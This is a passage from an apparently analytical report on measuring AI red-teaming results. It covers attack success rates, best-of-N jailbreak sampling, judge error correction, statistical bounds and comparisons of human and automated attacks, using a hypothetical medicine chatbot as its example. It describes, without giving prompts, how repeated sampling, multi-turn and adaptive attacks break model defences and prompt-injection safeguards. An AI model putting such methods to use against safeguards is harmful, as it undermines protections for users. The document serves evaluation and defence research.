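Weidinger and colleagues want AI developers to revise their tests using what they learn after release, and compare this with car safety. Regulators and campaigners first concentrated on bad drivers, then on how well a car protected the people inside it, and later on pedestrians and cyclists. Each change added a harm that the earlier tests had ignored. Similarly, if AI developers found that users often misapplied working code from a model, they could start testing whether the code was easy to understand.

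Revising a test makes its results harder to compare with earlier ones. OpenAI warns in an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 Sol model that readers should generally not compare its latest scores directly with those in older reports, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Similarly, after the medicine company added unsafe combinations to its definition, the failure rate might rise from 2.3 to 4 percent even if the chatbot had improved. To find out whether it had, the team would have to run the old version on the new test as well.

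## Errors and uncertainty in the reported rates

The medicine chatbot's measured failure rate of 2.3 percent came from 1,000 conversations, and another 1,000 of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. Statisticians often express this uncertainty with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95 percent of tests. If the conversations are independent, the interval here runs from about 1.5 to 3.4 percent. For parents who write in Spanish, with 15 failures in only 125 conversations, it runs from about 7 to 19 percent.

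Both intervals account only for chance. They assume that the judge makes no mistakes and that the results of different conversations are independent, and neither is likely to be true. A further problem with rates for attacks is that different teams use the same name for different quantities.

### What an attack success rate counts

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that researchers usually calculate an attack success rate as the share of *goals* achieved, although the name suggests the share of attempts that succeed. A goal is a harmful request, such as a request for help with a phishing website. The two shares are the same if the attacker gets one try at each goal. If the attacker gets several tries and only one has to work, the share of goals is usually higher.

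An attack with a 2 percent chance of success on each independent try has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. Two teams could therefore correctly report success rates of 2 percent and 64 percent for the same attack on the same chatbot, if one measured success per try and the other per 50 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, gave one method many more tries than the other. The first method, which had a success rate of 89 percent, collected 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The second, which had a success rate of 31 percent, collected only one response and submitted that. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98 percent of the time.

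Chouldechova and colleagues also looked at a large study of 17 jailbreak methods. As a baseline, that study sent 160 plain requests to a version of Llama 2 once each, and 31 percent succeeded. When they sent each request 50 times, with the model's randomness set high, 83 percent succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods, also with about 50 tries, reached 88 percent. The comparison is rough because the two judges were not identical, but much of a jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may come from repetition.

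Harmless prompts also inflate the attack success rate, because a model that answers them is counted as having failed. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which the companies' policies would not forbid on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought a response to only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

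The average success rate for one try is not enough to calculate the rate for 50 tries. For example, 100 requests might have an average success rate of 2 percent per try. If every request has a 2 percent chance on each try, about 64 of them will succeed at least once in 50 tries. If two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, only two will succeed even after 50 tries each.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread of probabilities with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries *N*, it gives

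success rate after *N* tries ≈ 1 − *C* × *N*^(−α)

where *C* and α depend on the spread. A small α means that many requests almost never succeed, so more tries help only slowly. If an attack has achieved 60 percent of its goals after 100 tries at each and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84 percent after 1,000 tries. With α at 0.1, it predicts only 68 percent.

The ranking of two attacks can change with the number of tries. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to the prompt was less successful than a rival on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, according to their abstract (their introduction gives 1.25). A simpler method was off by about 12 points.

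### When the judge is wrong

Now suppose that 1 percent of a chatbot's responses are harmful. The judge has a *sensitivity* of 90 percent, which means it flags 90 percent of harmful responses, and a *specificity* of 98 percent, which means it passes 98 percent of harmless ones. Of 10,000 responses, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 2 percent of the 9,900 harmless responses, which is 198. The total is 288, so the observed rate is 2.88 percent, almost three times the true rate. In general,

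observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0088 / 0.88, or 1 percent. The formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, using a sample of human-labelled responses to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

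The corrected rate is very sensitive to the estimate of the judge's specificity. If the team put the specificity at 99 percent instead of 98, the corrected rate would be 2.1 percent, and at 97 percent it would be below zero. Errors of this size are realistic, because a sample of 500 harmless responses leaves a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points on the specificity. When failures are rare, it is often safer to have people read every flagged response, although this does not recover the failures the judge missed.

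The formula is also unreliable when the judge is barely better than guessing, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The formula then divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected figure becomes unstable in this case and its confidence interval can widen sharply.

*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test run that reported a large number of jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that scorers that look for telltale words catch roughly 90 percent of harmful responses but also flag roughly 30 percent of harmless ones. At those rates, if 1 percent of responses were harmful, only about 3 in every 100 flagged responses would be real failures.

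When an attack is tried repeatedly, the judge has more chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. Suppose a chatbot never gives a harmful response, but the judge wrongly flags 2 percent of its responses. If an attack counts as successful when the judge flags any of 50 responses, and the false alarms are independent, the reported success rate will be about 64 percent.

### How often model judges err

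Judges built on language models usually do better than word matching, but their error rates vary widely. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested commercial models against common jailbreaks. Its judge used GPT-5.4-mini to score each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and counted a jailbreak as successful only if all three scores were high enough. Staff with red-teaming experience labelled 600 responses by hand. Against these labels, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless responses and missed 23.6 percent of the harmful ones, including 11.4 percent of those in cybersecurity and 33 percent of those in biology.

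A judge with these error rates overstates low rates and understates high ones. It would turn a true rate of 1 percent into about 3 percent and a true rate of 50 percent into about 39 percent. The two kinds of error would cancel out at a true rate of about 9 percent.

For 400 of the 600 examples, FAR.AI chose responses to balance the judge's positive and negative verdicts. If the judge normally flags fewer than half of all responses, this sample contains too many false alarms and too few misses. An analyst would have to reweight the sample before using the error rates in the correction.

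Papers also calculate error rates in different ways. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares a judge with human experts on 270 responses and gives a false positive rate of 3.7 percent and a false negative rate of 9.6 percent. Both are shares of all 270 responses, so neither can be used in the formula. The paper's other figures imply that the judge flagged about 13 percent of the harmless responses and missed about 13 percent of the harmful ones.

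Other judges mostly raise false alarms. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that process audio, compares its judge's verdicts with human ones on 500 responses. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) does the same for 855 pairs of responses from AI agents. In each pair, one response was produced with access to memories of earlier tasks and the other without.

| Study | Harmless responses wrongly flagged | Harmful responses missed |
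|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% |
| *SARSteer* | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 16.5% | 1.1% |

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers ran several attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22 percent. The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges did only slightly better than chance, and HarmBench's classifier was right only 45 percent of the time for one combination of model and attack.

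The title overstates the evidence. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the set as harmful, so these cases are unusually hard, and the set doesn't show how many harmful responses that judge missed. The title is still a fair warning about attacks that generate many responses and stop at the first one a judge flags, because they tend to collect such cases.

Repeated scoring, as in Microsoft's pipeline, helps only a little, because a judge that misreads a response once will usually misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that, on one benchmark, ten ratings from the same model contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Adding different judges does not fully solve the problem either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several behaviours on which nearly all the judges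 agreed and were wrong.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means that the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. Comparing the best of 392 tries with the result of a single try fails this condition, however accurate the judge is. The second is *measurement validity*, which means that each rate must be a sound measurement of the quantity it estimates. The prompts must therefore represent the intended attacks, and the judge must apply the intended definition of harm.

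Using the same judge for both systems does not guarantee that the second condition holds. In an example from the paper, two systems each have a true success rate of 50 percent, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's responses correctly. But it catches 76 percent of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless ones. For the second system, these figures are 90 and 30 percent. As a result, the measured success rates are 46 percent for the first system and 60 percent for the second.

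In the comparison of agents with and without memory, the judge's errors nearly doubled the measured effect of memory. Among the 855 pairs, the judge flagged violations in 13.3 percent of responses without memory and 33.6 percent of those with it, a difference of about 20 percentage points. The human labels give 9.7 and 20.7 percent, a difference of 11 points, so memory did make the agents less safe.

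Different attack methods can also produce different kinds of judge error. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that randomly changes a prompt and samples many responses had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the researchers allowed for false alarms.

A harmless change in the medicine chatbot's style could distort the reported overdose rate. For example, the new version might state the adult dose to warn parents against it. A judge that flags answers because they contain that number would report more overdoses, even if the new version was safer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking and reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and each attack method. A team that uses one set of human labels to correct the rates for several models assumes that the judge errs in the same way on all of them.

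### No failures in 3,000 tests

If the company repairs the chatbot and then runs 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the true failure rate is about 0.1 percent. At a failure rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^3,000, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent and lower when *p* is higher. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this bound.

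The bound of 0.1 percent applies only to the kinds of conversation the team tested. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 0.1 percent, because that probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe beforehand. The bound rises if the judge misses failures, to about 0.13 percent for a judge that catches 76 percent of harmful responses, as FAR.AI's did on its labelled sample.

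A group tested in only a few conversations can look safer than it is. The medicine chatbot had no failures in 125 conversations with simulated school nurses, but the upper bound on its failure rate for that group is 2.4 percent, the same as the rate observed for grandparents.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a system with a given failure rate would complete a test without a failure. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

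| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Finding no failures in 520 prompts is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 percent but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. A team would need about 3 million tests without a failure to put an upper bound of one in a million on the rate.

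### Why 4,800 responses can be worth 131

Tests built from the same seed prompt are rarely independent. The 4,800 responses made from 40 seeds form 40 groups of 120, and a chatbot that mishandles one wording of a question will probably mishandle others. The within-group correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 if responses to the same seed are no more alike than responses to different seeds, and 1 if every response to a seed has the same outcome.

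The *design effect*, which the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys, shows how much the correlation increases the variance of the estimated rate. With ρ at 0.3,

design effect = 1 + (120 − 1) × 0.3 = 36.7

effective sample size = 4,800 / 36.7 ≈ 131

The 4,800 responses therefore contain about as much information as 131 independent ones. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, a factor of about 6 here. If 10 percent of the responses were failures, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. Treating the responses as independent would give 0.8 points.

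Adding more variants barely increases the effective sample size. Doubling the number of repeats to produce 9,600 responses would raise it from 131 to 132. Writing 40 more seeds, with 120 responses each, would raise it to about 262.

The same applies when a test asks one question in many languages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the translations as a group and recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that calculates the uncertainty from the groups themselves, without assuming a value for ρ.

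A run with no failures needs a different method. If all 4,800 responses were harmless, dividing 3 by 4,800 would give an upper bound of 0.06 percent, which is far too low. Dividing 3 by the effective sample size of 131 gives 2.3 percent, but Kaur warns against using an effective sample size in an exact bound, because the design effect is only an approximation for the variance. It is better to use a model that represents the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial. The team can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, so it has to use earlier runs or assume a cautiously high value.

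Developers' reports don't always make clear what they have counted. Kaur gives the example of the documentation for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The interval for the share of prompts that can cause a failure is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. Users would want to know the share of *responses* that were failures, since responses are what they receive, but it can't be calculated from the document.

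Adaptive attacks reduce the number of independent trials even further. A red teamer or attacker model that sends a hundred probes, each based on the response to the last, has carried out one trial by Kaur's definition. A second independent trial would require starting again with a different person or random seed.

### Forecasting failures at the scale of real use

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be just under 0.1 percent, which would mean almost 1,000 failures in a million conversations. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a test far smaller than the product's eventual use. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

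Jones and colleagues use the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the chance that the model's response to it will show a particular behaviour. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers measure how fast the highest values rise as the number of queries grows, and extend the trend to larger numbers of queries.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold step, it will be about 2.7 for the top 1 in 10,000 and about 1.8 for the top 1 in 100,000, which is a probability of about 1.7 percent. The developer should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 queries to draw the dangerous response about once in 60 tries, although no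 query in the test came close to that rate. The actual method fits its trend to the ten highest values in the test.

The forecast assumes that the highest probabilities follow this pattern beyond the range of the test, and that the test queries come from the same distribution as those the model will receive in use. The second assumption fails when attackers change their approach or customers find new uses for a model.

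Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

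A tenfold error is large, but a rough warning can still be useful when the test contains no failures. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which is quicker than sampling responses but ignores other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment they sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the method still worked fairly well. No forecast went beyond a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

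Failures can also accumulate even if no single query is especially dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is about 63 percent.

These forecasts apply only to behaviours that somebody has defined. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) considers the chance that the next session will reveal a new type of failure. One bound it examines uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If a test keeps producing types of failure seen only once, it has probably not found every type. With six such types in 3,000 sessions, a standard estimate of the chance of a new type in the next session is 6/3,000, or 0.2 percent.

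### Whether the rates are worth reporting

Some critics conclude that so many sources of error make these rates close to worthless. Kaur accepts most of their criticism but rejects that conclusion, because the strength of the evidence can be calculated for each claim. Finding no failures on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5 percent as if it is 1 percent, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05 percent as if it is 0.1 percent, so it is very weak evidence for the lower rate in that case.

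Comparing two versions of a product avoids some of the difficulties. If the team keeps the prompts, the number of tries, the judge and the scoring rule the same, many of the errors affect both versions equally. Suppose an update halves the true failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. With a judge that has 90 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity, the measured rate would fall from 2.88 to 2.44 percent. Both measured rates are too high and the improvement looks smaller than it is, but they correctly show that the failure rate fell.

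Such a comparison still needs a large test. According to Kaur, a team with a perfect judge would need about 3,679 independent prompts per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement. With the imperfect judge, the same formula gives about 16,500 prompts per version, because false alarms hide much of the difference. The judge also has to make the same errors on both versions, which the team can check by having people label a sample of responses from each.

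Developers could make their rates much easier to interpret by publishing more of what they already know. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and tests. None of the nine documents stated how closely related the tests were.

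## What each layer costs and what it covers

A developer with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each layer. The table shows what each layer costs, which failures it can find, and what claim its results support.

| | Manual red teaming | Automated red teaming | Systematic measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main expense | Skilled people's time | Setting up the tool and reviewing flagged responses | Defining the failure, building the test and checking the judge |
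| Speed | Tens of probes per person per day | Thousands of probes overnight | Slow to build, quick to run again |
| Repeatability | Low, because another team would try other things | High for stored probes, lower when an attacker model writes new ones | High if the prompts, settings and judge stay fixed |
| Failures it finds best | New kinds of harm, and harms that only an expert would recognise | Variants of a known failure, and new ways to cause a known harm | Differences between groups of users, versions and products |
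| Failures it tends to miss | Rare failures, and variants nobody has time to try | Harms outside the objective or the judge's rule | Harms outside the definition, and attacks that adapt |
| Claim it supports | This failure can happen | This failure extends to these variants, or this search found none within its budget | This failure occurs at about this rate in conversations like those tested |

### An illustrative budget

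Suppose the medicine company runs its 4,800 automated tests at 2 cents each, which costs $96. If the judge flags 5 percent of the responses, somebody has to read 240 of them. At 3 minutes each, that takes 12 hours and costs $1,200 at $100 an hour, bringing the total to $1,296. Writing, sending and judging 4,800 probes by hand, at 12 an hour, would take 400 hours and cost $40,000.

Review accounts for 93 percent of the total cost of automated red teaming. Halving the price of a test would save $48, while halving the number of responses the judge flags would save $600. If the team also read a random 5 percent of the responses the judge passed, to look for missed failures, the total would rise to about $2,400. These figures exclude the cost of writing the seed prompts and setting up the tool.

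The cost of manual work varies greatly with who does it. Crowdworkers in Anthropic's study were paid at least $1.54 per attack, compared with $8.33 per probe in the example. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024), experienced red teamers took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes for each successful attack, depending on the defence. At $100 an hour, that would be $21 to $29 per success, not counting failed attempts.

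The $40,000 figure makes automation look better than it should, because nobody would pay a pharmacist to type 120 versions of one question. For $1,296, the company could buy about 13 hours of her time, enough for 155 probes that each test a different idea. The automated run tests only 40 ideas, at about $32 each. A person may therefore be cheaper for trying something new, although automation is cheaper for finding out how far a weakness extends.

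Measurement costs a lot to set up but little to repeat. Suppose experts spend 40 hours on the definition and the test questions, and people label 600 responses at 3 minutes each to check the judge. At $100 an hour, this preparation costs $7,000. If each run of 1,000 conversations costs $100, testing one version of the chatbot costs $7,100, while testing ten costs $8,000, or $800 per version. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because the team should check the judge again when the chatbot's style changes.

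### The Crucible study

The budget shows what a probe costs but not how likely it is to succeed. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares manual and automated attacks, using 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. The data come from Crucible, a free online platform where people practise attacking AI systems, which is run by the researchers' employer, Dreadnode. In a typical challenge, the player tries to make a chatbot reveal a secret string or the contents of a hidden database table. Players can type into a chat window or send requests from a program.

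Players who used automation for at least part of a challenge solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked only by hand. The rate was 76.9 percent for purely automated attacks and 63.1 percent for those that mixed the two approaches. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so players' choice of challenges does not fully explain the overall gap. But some of these per-challenge comparisons are very weak, because several challenges had only one or two automated solutions.

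Mulla and colleagues report that only 5.2 percent of users automated their attacks, but this figure appears to be the share of user–challenge pairs that involved automation (347 of about 6,630). The share of users who did so could be higher or lower.

Manual solvers were often faster when they succeeded. The paper reports that they were 5.2 times faster, although its median times of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation give a ratio of 7.7. Part of this gap in speed arises because players have no reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes. The paper suggests that automation is best for systematic searches and people for creative puzzles, but its timings don't fit this neatly. People were faster on systematic searches, by a median of 13 minutes, while automation was faster by 12 minutes when the model was connected to another system, such as a database.

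Dreadnode did not ask players whether they had used a program, so the researchers had to infer it. They grouped each player's requests into sessions, starting a new one after a pause of more than five minutes. They labelled a session automated if it contained over 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in any minute, and manual if it contained ten or fewer. They then trained a classifier on these and some hand-labelled sessions, and used it to find other likely cases for two language models to examine. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881. Under the stated rule, a session counted if either model flagged it, so the total should have been at least 881, but it was 868. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

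This method partly measures persistence instead of automation. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged eight. A visitor who lost interest after three messages counted as a manual failure, while someone still trying after a thousand requests counted as automated. Half of all users made at most 18 attempts across the whole platform, and 41 percent never solved a challenge.

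Players also chose their own approach, and those who could write an attack program probably knew more about security than the average visitor. Of the 347 pairs with automation, 187 also included manual sessions but were counted as automated, so a player might have found the right idea by hand and used a program only to complete the attack. The bias can run in either direction, because quick solutions to easy puzzles count as manual successes, while the most determined players of hard puzzles tend to count as automated.

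The puzzle format also favors software because the player knows the goal and the platform immediately confirms a correct answer. A program can send hundreds of variations and stop when one works, as in an automated session that succeeded on its 614th request. Product testers often don't know what they are looking for, and their judge can be wrong. Crucible is good evidence that persistent automated search helps extract a known secret, but we can learn little from it about who would have discovered the toddler's overdose.

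### Skilled people against defended models

People did much better in the study by Li and colleagues, most of whom worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. The study measured how often experienced red teamers and six automated attacks elicited 240 harmful behaviours, drawn from HarmBench, in four versions of a small Llama 3 model, each with a different defence. Against three of the defences, people succeeded 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more often than all six automated attacks combined. Against the fourth, a closed system called CYGNET, people succeeded 70.4 percent of the time. CYGNET's developers had reported no successful automated attacks, but Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the test conditions differed.

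The conditions favoured people. Each tester had up to 30 minutes to send any number of messages, and up to three testers could work on the same behaviour. The automated attacks sent only one message per conversation. About 92 percent of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, so the longer conversations may explain much of the gap. However, two of the automated methods could use the model's internal parameters, which the people could not see. Li and colleagues say that human testing cost "orders of magnitude" more and that their results do not prove people are better attackers.

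Automated attacks have since become better at long conversations. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that the attack's success rate rose over six turns against all four target models, although later turns added less.

In the Scale AI study, CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than one of the other defences did, but human testers broke CYGNET more often than that defence. This matters even to a developer who cares only about rates, because relying on the automated results would have meant choosing the defence that was weaker against people.

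People also did better than automated attacks in a separate test on a model trained to forget dangerous biological knowledge. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found the task too hard to complete in 30 minutes, so the researchers gave them 240 hours in total for 43 questions. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. At $100 an hour, their time would have cost $24,000.

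Later evidence suggests that the important difference may be between fixed and adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Participants in a red-teaming competition, more than 500 in all, succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks succeeded in none.

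The researchers also adapted automated attacks to each defence and gave them large computing budgets. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. Against two prompt injection defences, fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent, while an adapted automated search exceeded 95 percent. People in the competition also broke both, with 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

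Nasr and colleagues still consider people the most effective at designing attacks against a particular defence. Their automated results also depended on human skill, because the researchers chose and tuned the method for each defence. They deliberately ignored the cost of an attack, so a developer can't use the study to decide whether to spend the next $10,000 on testers or computing.

A high success rate alone does not show that an automated attacker is good. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes 674 automated attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model, 85 percent of which counted as successful. Attacks that did not disguise the prompt still succeeded 80 percent of the time. When a target fails this easily, success rates can't be used to tell an excellent attacker from a mediocre one, whether human or automated.

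### Forty-seven findings against twelve

In *Automated Red-Teaming Framework for Large Language Model Security Assessment*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025) compare an automated search with manual testing by counting the distinct weaknesses each finds. Three AI safety specialists, each with over five years' experience, tested the target in eight-hour sessions. They followed a set procedure that included brainstorming, free exploration and checking one another's findings.

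| | Specialists | Automated search |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses found | 12 | 47 |
| High severity | 8 | 21 |
| Not previously reported | 3 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 8% | 11% |
| Reproducible | 92% | 89% |

The specialists were a reasonable but small baseline. Judging by the paper's rates of 1.5 and 5.9 findings an hour, both sides had eight hours. At its stated speed of 120 evaluations a minute, the automated system could have run 57,600 evaluations in that time. The comparison controls for elapsed time, but not for cost or effort.

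Two thirds of the specialists' findings were serious, compared with 45 percent of those from the automated search, although the automated search found more serious weaknesses in total. The claimed time savings are harder to accept. If each specialist worked one eight-hour session, together they spent 24 hours on 12 findings, or two hours per finding. Wei and colleagues state that automation saves 3.9 expert hours per finding, which is more than the experts would have spent.

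It is also unclear what the paper tested. Wei and colleagues call the target, GPT-OSS-20B, "hypothetical", but OpenAI released a real model of that name in 2025. Some findings are doubtful too. In one example, the model produced a credit card number and a patient's medical record, supposedly from its training data. The paper classifies this as a leak but acknowledges that the data was fabricated. The ratio of 47 to 12 is weak evidence for automation until somebody repeats the comparison on a clearly identified model.

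### Why the number of prompts does not measure coverage

The company's 4,800 responses come from only 40 ideas, so the number of responses is a poor measure of coverage. The success rate is no better. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had language models repeatedly attack a conventional computer system with known weaknesses. Gemini Flash-Lite fully compromised the system in 85 percent of its runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 56 percent. But GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs, so it would be more useful to a team trying to find as many routes as possible.

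Wei and colleagues measure coverage as the share of harm categories in which a method found at least one weakness. This mixes up the quality of the testing with the safety of the target. A team that tested all six categories thoroughly and found nothing would score zero.

A better approach is to list the harms, users, languages and functions that matter and record which combinations the team has tried. Suppose the medicine company lists five harms, four types of user (parents, grandparents, teenagers and attackers), three languages and four functions. This gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 combinations. The table shows the 20 combinations for parents who use English, with the number of seed prompts for each.

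| Harm | Typed question | Photo of a label | Spoken question | Question about an earlier chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delayed emergency care | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe combination of medicines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal of a safe question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leak of private information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the tool also translates every seed into Spanish, the team covers two more cells. If the other converters change only the wording or encoding, all 4,800 responses fall into four of the 240 cells. The grid clearly shows that the team has never tested what happens when a parent photographs a label.

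Spreading the tests evenly would put 20 responses in each cell for the same $96. It would also require a seed for every cell, which would take 20 hours to write and cost $2,000 at the manual speed in the cost model. Twenty responses without a failure would be weak evidence, because even if they were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the cell's failure rate would be about 14 percent. A broad first pass can reveal common failures, and the team can then add tests where it has found problems or where a failure would be especially dangerous.

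If 240 seeds are too many, the team can cover every *pair* of conditions, such as overdoses with photographs or grandparents with Spanish. As few as 20 well-chosen seeds can do this, because each seed covers six pairs. But such a set could miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as an overdose that occurs only when a grandparent asks in Spanish.

Some cells will matter much more than others, and some may be impossible. The team should record why it left a cell empty, so that a deliberate omission doesn't look like an oversight. A full grid still covers only the harms and conditions on the list, so the team needs open-ended manual testing to find missing rows.

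### What would settle the comparison

A fair test would give people and automated tools equal budgets to attack the same target, then count the distinct failures that reviewers could verify. It should also include a team that uses both on the same budget, since many developers already do.

A comparison of human and automated attacks has to use the same target because success depends heavily on the target. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes an automated system that attacked five defended models in one tournament. It succeeded 66 percent of the time against one of them and 15.5 percent against another. If people had attacked only the easier model and software only the harder one, the difference would have looked like a large human advantage.

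The budget should include set-up, computing and review as well as the testers' time. Repeating the test with several budgets would also be useful, because people might find more problems than automation does with $1,000 but fewer with $50,000. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on software security, proposes tracking the cost per accepted vulnerability, so a tool gets no credit for reports that reviewers reject. The same measure would work here if reviewers grouped findings with the same underlying weakness and did not know whether a person or a program had made them.

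Some failures are easy to verify if the researchers prepare the target. *ACEA* (2026) hides invented account numbers and codes in its target chatbots, then checks each apparent leak against the list. This check would have rejected the fabricated credit card number in the study by Wei and colleagues. It would not help verify that a dose is unsafe, which a pharmacist would have to assess.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of attacker and target, so one run per side would not be enough. Thirty runs are cheap for software, but 30 human teams with budgets of $1,296 each would cost almost $39,000.

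The researchers should also report how many weaknesses the specialists and the automated search both found. The totals of 12 and 47 don't show whether the automated search found everything the specialists did or missed all of it. If six weaknesses were on both lists, a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations would put the total at 12 × 47 / 6 = 94. Together, the two searches would have found 53 of these, leaving 41 undiscovered. The method assumes that the searches are independent and that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, both tend to find the obvious weaknesses, so the true number left would probably be higher.

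## The order of testing from design to after release

Microsoft's planning guide recommends a round of manual red teaming before systematic measurement or new safeguards, because a test can count only failures that somebody has already defined. If the medicine company had started with a large test for abusive language, it might have got a perfect score without learning anything about overdoses.

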